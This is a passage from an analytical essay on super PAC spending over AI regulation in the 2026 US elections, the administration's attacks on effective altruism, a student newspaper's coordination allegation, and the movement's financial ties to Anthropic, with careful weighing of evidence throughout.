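Based on federal filings up to 6 November, Gage counts $27.9 million in spending on candidates by the industry's super PACs and $44.4 million, about 59% more, by super PACs that favoured regulation.

That comparison understates the industry's spending. Leading the Future had raised $75.8 million by July, according to Citation Needed, and finished the campaign with just over $20 million, so it spent at least $55 million, about twice what Gage counts for the whole industry side. Some of the gap may be overheads and general publicity. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the network sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

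The anonymous tracker lists two Meta committees, with $65 million between them, as dormant. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, according to Curi.

### What the money bought

The most expensive race was the June primary in which Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, sought a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. According to Bot Mutiny, the race accounted for more than two-fifths of the two networks' primary spending. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. The industry's money may have kept Bores out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

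By July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, as had everyone Public First supported except Bores, according to a news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This is weak evidence of influence, because a group can improve its record by backing people who were going to win anyway. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that most of the races in which the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent money were for safe seats.

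The November results are not much better evidence. In South Carolina, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so Graham might have lost even without any AI money in the race.

Gage names nine candidates that Public First backed. All four Democrats won, but Pete Ricketts in Nebraska was the only one of the five Republicans who did. The same network supported all nine, so the candidate's party seems to have mattered far more than Public First's help.

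The same caution applies to the two groups that attacked candidates. Gage credits them with eleven wins out of eleven, but this counts Senator Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him. Of the ten people they defeated, nine were Republicans running in a very good year for Democrats. The tenth was a Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, so there is a stronger case that Guardrails Alliance made a difference in his race, though one race cannot settle the question.

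Many voters would not have known that a campaign was connected to AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

Representative Lori Trahan, the main Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act, still took the result as a mandate, arguing in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the public had backed AI guardrails. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, which gives her argument some support. But the question combined two subjects, and voters also went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone who objects to a data center's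 noise or electricity use may have no opinion about testing frontier models.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside those local contests, but expects the election to change policy anyway. Members of Congress had seen the industry's money fail in close races, so they had less reason to fear it, whether or not the money had affected the results.

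### The administration's attacks

Political attacks on the donors had begun a year earlier. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist advising President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research. Sacks cited a poll as evidence that "propaganda money" had changed opinion. In the poll, 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States.

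Weiss-Blatt has a good case that a small circle of donors paid for many of the organizations. But her $1 billion covers efforts to study and reduce the risk, including technical research, and most of that is not publicity. The poll doesn't support Sacks's claim either. In an Ipsos survey conducted before ChatGPT's release, the figures were already 78 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. The American figure later rose by four points, when it should have fallen if propaganda had turned Americans against AI after 2022.

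Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential and unprecedented risks in AI, and that it supported nonpartisan work. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers that concerned the billionaires. He added that a risk is no less serious because rich people believe in it.

Sacks has his own network. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives at his venture capital firm are among the directors of a group called Innovation Council Action.

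By September 2026 defence officials were also attacking effective altruism. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military. Nolan and Forlini interpret the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider worries about AI before those worries led to laws. The posts came soon after Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head leading AI companies, had loudly and publicly voiced the fears that the administration was blaming on the movement.

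### Public concern after the attacks

Nolan and Forlini think hostility to AI grew after the administration began its campaign. They cite a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The result suggests that Adelstein's description of public worries was out of date within a year, but a single poll cannot show that opinion changed or why.

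Even a rise in concern would be hard to explain, because the break-in at Hugging Face, the companies' warnings and many local fights over data centers also happened in the summer of 2026. To isolate the effect of the attacks, a pollster would need to ask the same question before and after them, and compare people who had seen them with people who had not. The attacks clearly did not persuade most Americans that the danger was imaginary, though concern might have been higher without them.

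### The claim of coordination

The most detailed version of the charge appeared on 29 October 2026 in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) alleges that effective altruists planned to exploit the Hugging Face incident. Wang's main evidence is the July letter from AI company employees, which Encode organized with help from another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards. Wang traces both organizations to effective altruism.

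The connections he lists are mostly easy to check:

- Guidelight's Page Hedley has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015, spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016, and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025.
- Longview received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund.
- Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, gave money in April 2026 to Public First's Democratic super PAC.
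- Anthropic is among the largest sources of campaign money for Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, two sponsors of the July bills.

These facts are good evidence that the organizers knew one another, shared donors and wanted similar things, but some of the facts have little to do with the letter. The FTX fund collapsed in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley joined Longview. Wang also counts Adler's past work at the Roots of Progress Institute as a tie to effective altruism, but that institute promotes technological progress, so it is an unlikely source of support for a slowdown.

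Organizing a letter takes some coordination, and Encode and Guidelight didn't hide their part in it, but that doesn't show a premeditated campaign. For that, Wang would need evidence from before 21 July, such as a message, budget or meeting, that funders or organizers had agreed on what to do after an incident. Shared donors and old jobs aren't enough, because by that standard Sacks and Innovation Council Action would be running a conspiracy too.

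### Too close to the industry

Critics on the other side think the same connections make the movement too weak. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI made a similar complaint in 2023.

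Williams's article appeared in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that the Center for AI Safety launched in 2025. The center received about $12.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, so the article is partly a dispute within the field the donors built. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has warned in the magazine that some utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of happy machines.

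Anthropic's stock market listing, on the day the article came out, strengthens Williams's concern about money. A 10% fall in the share price would cut the value of the company's charitable pledge by $7.5 billion. Donors who hope to fund safety work with those shares therefore have a reason to dislike any law that would seriously slow Anthropic down. Moskovitz transferred his own stake to his charity, but the incentive remains because the charity has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Stan makes a related point about Redwood, whose independence from the companies may depend on grants that rise and fall with the companies' value.

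So far these ties have not stopped the safety groups from disagreeing with Anthropic. Many AI safety advocates criticized the company's draft bill, and several funded groups had asked the Senate for stricter rules. A harder test will be whether Anthropic's newly rich employees fund campaigns that could lower the value of their shares. By early December, those shares had been trading for barely two weeks.
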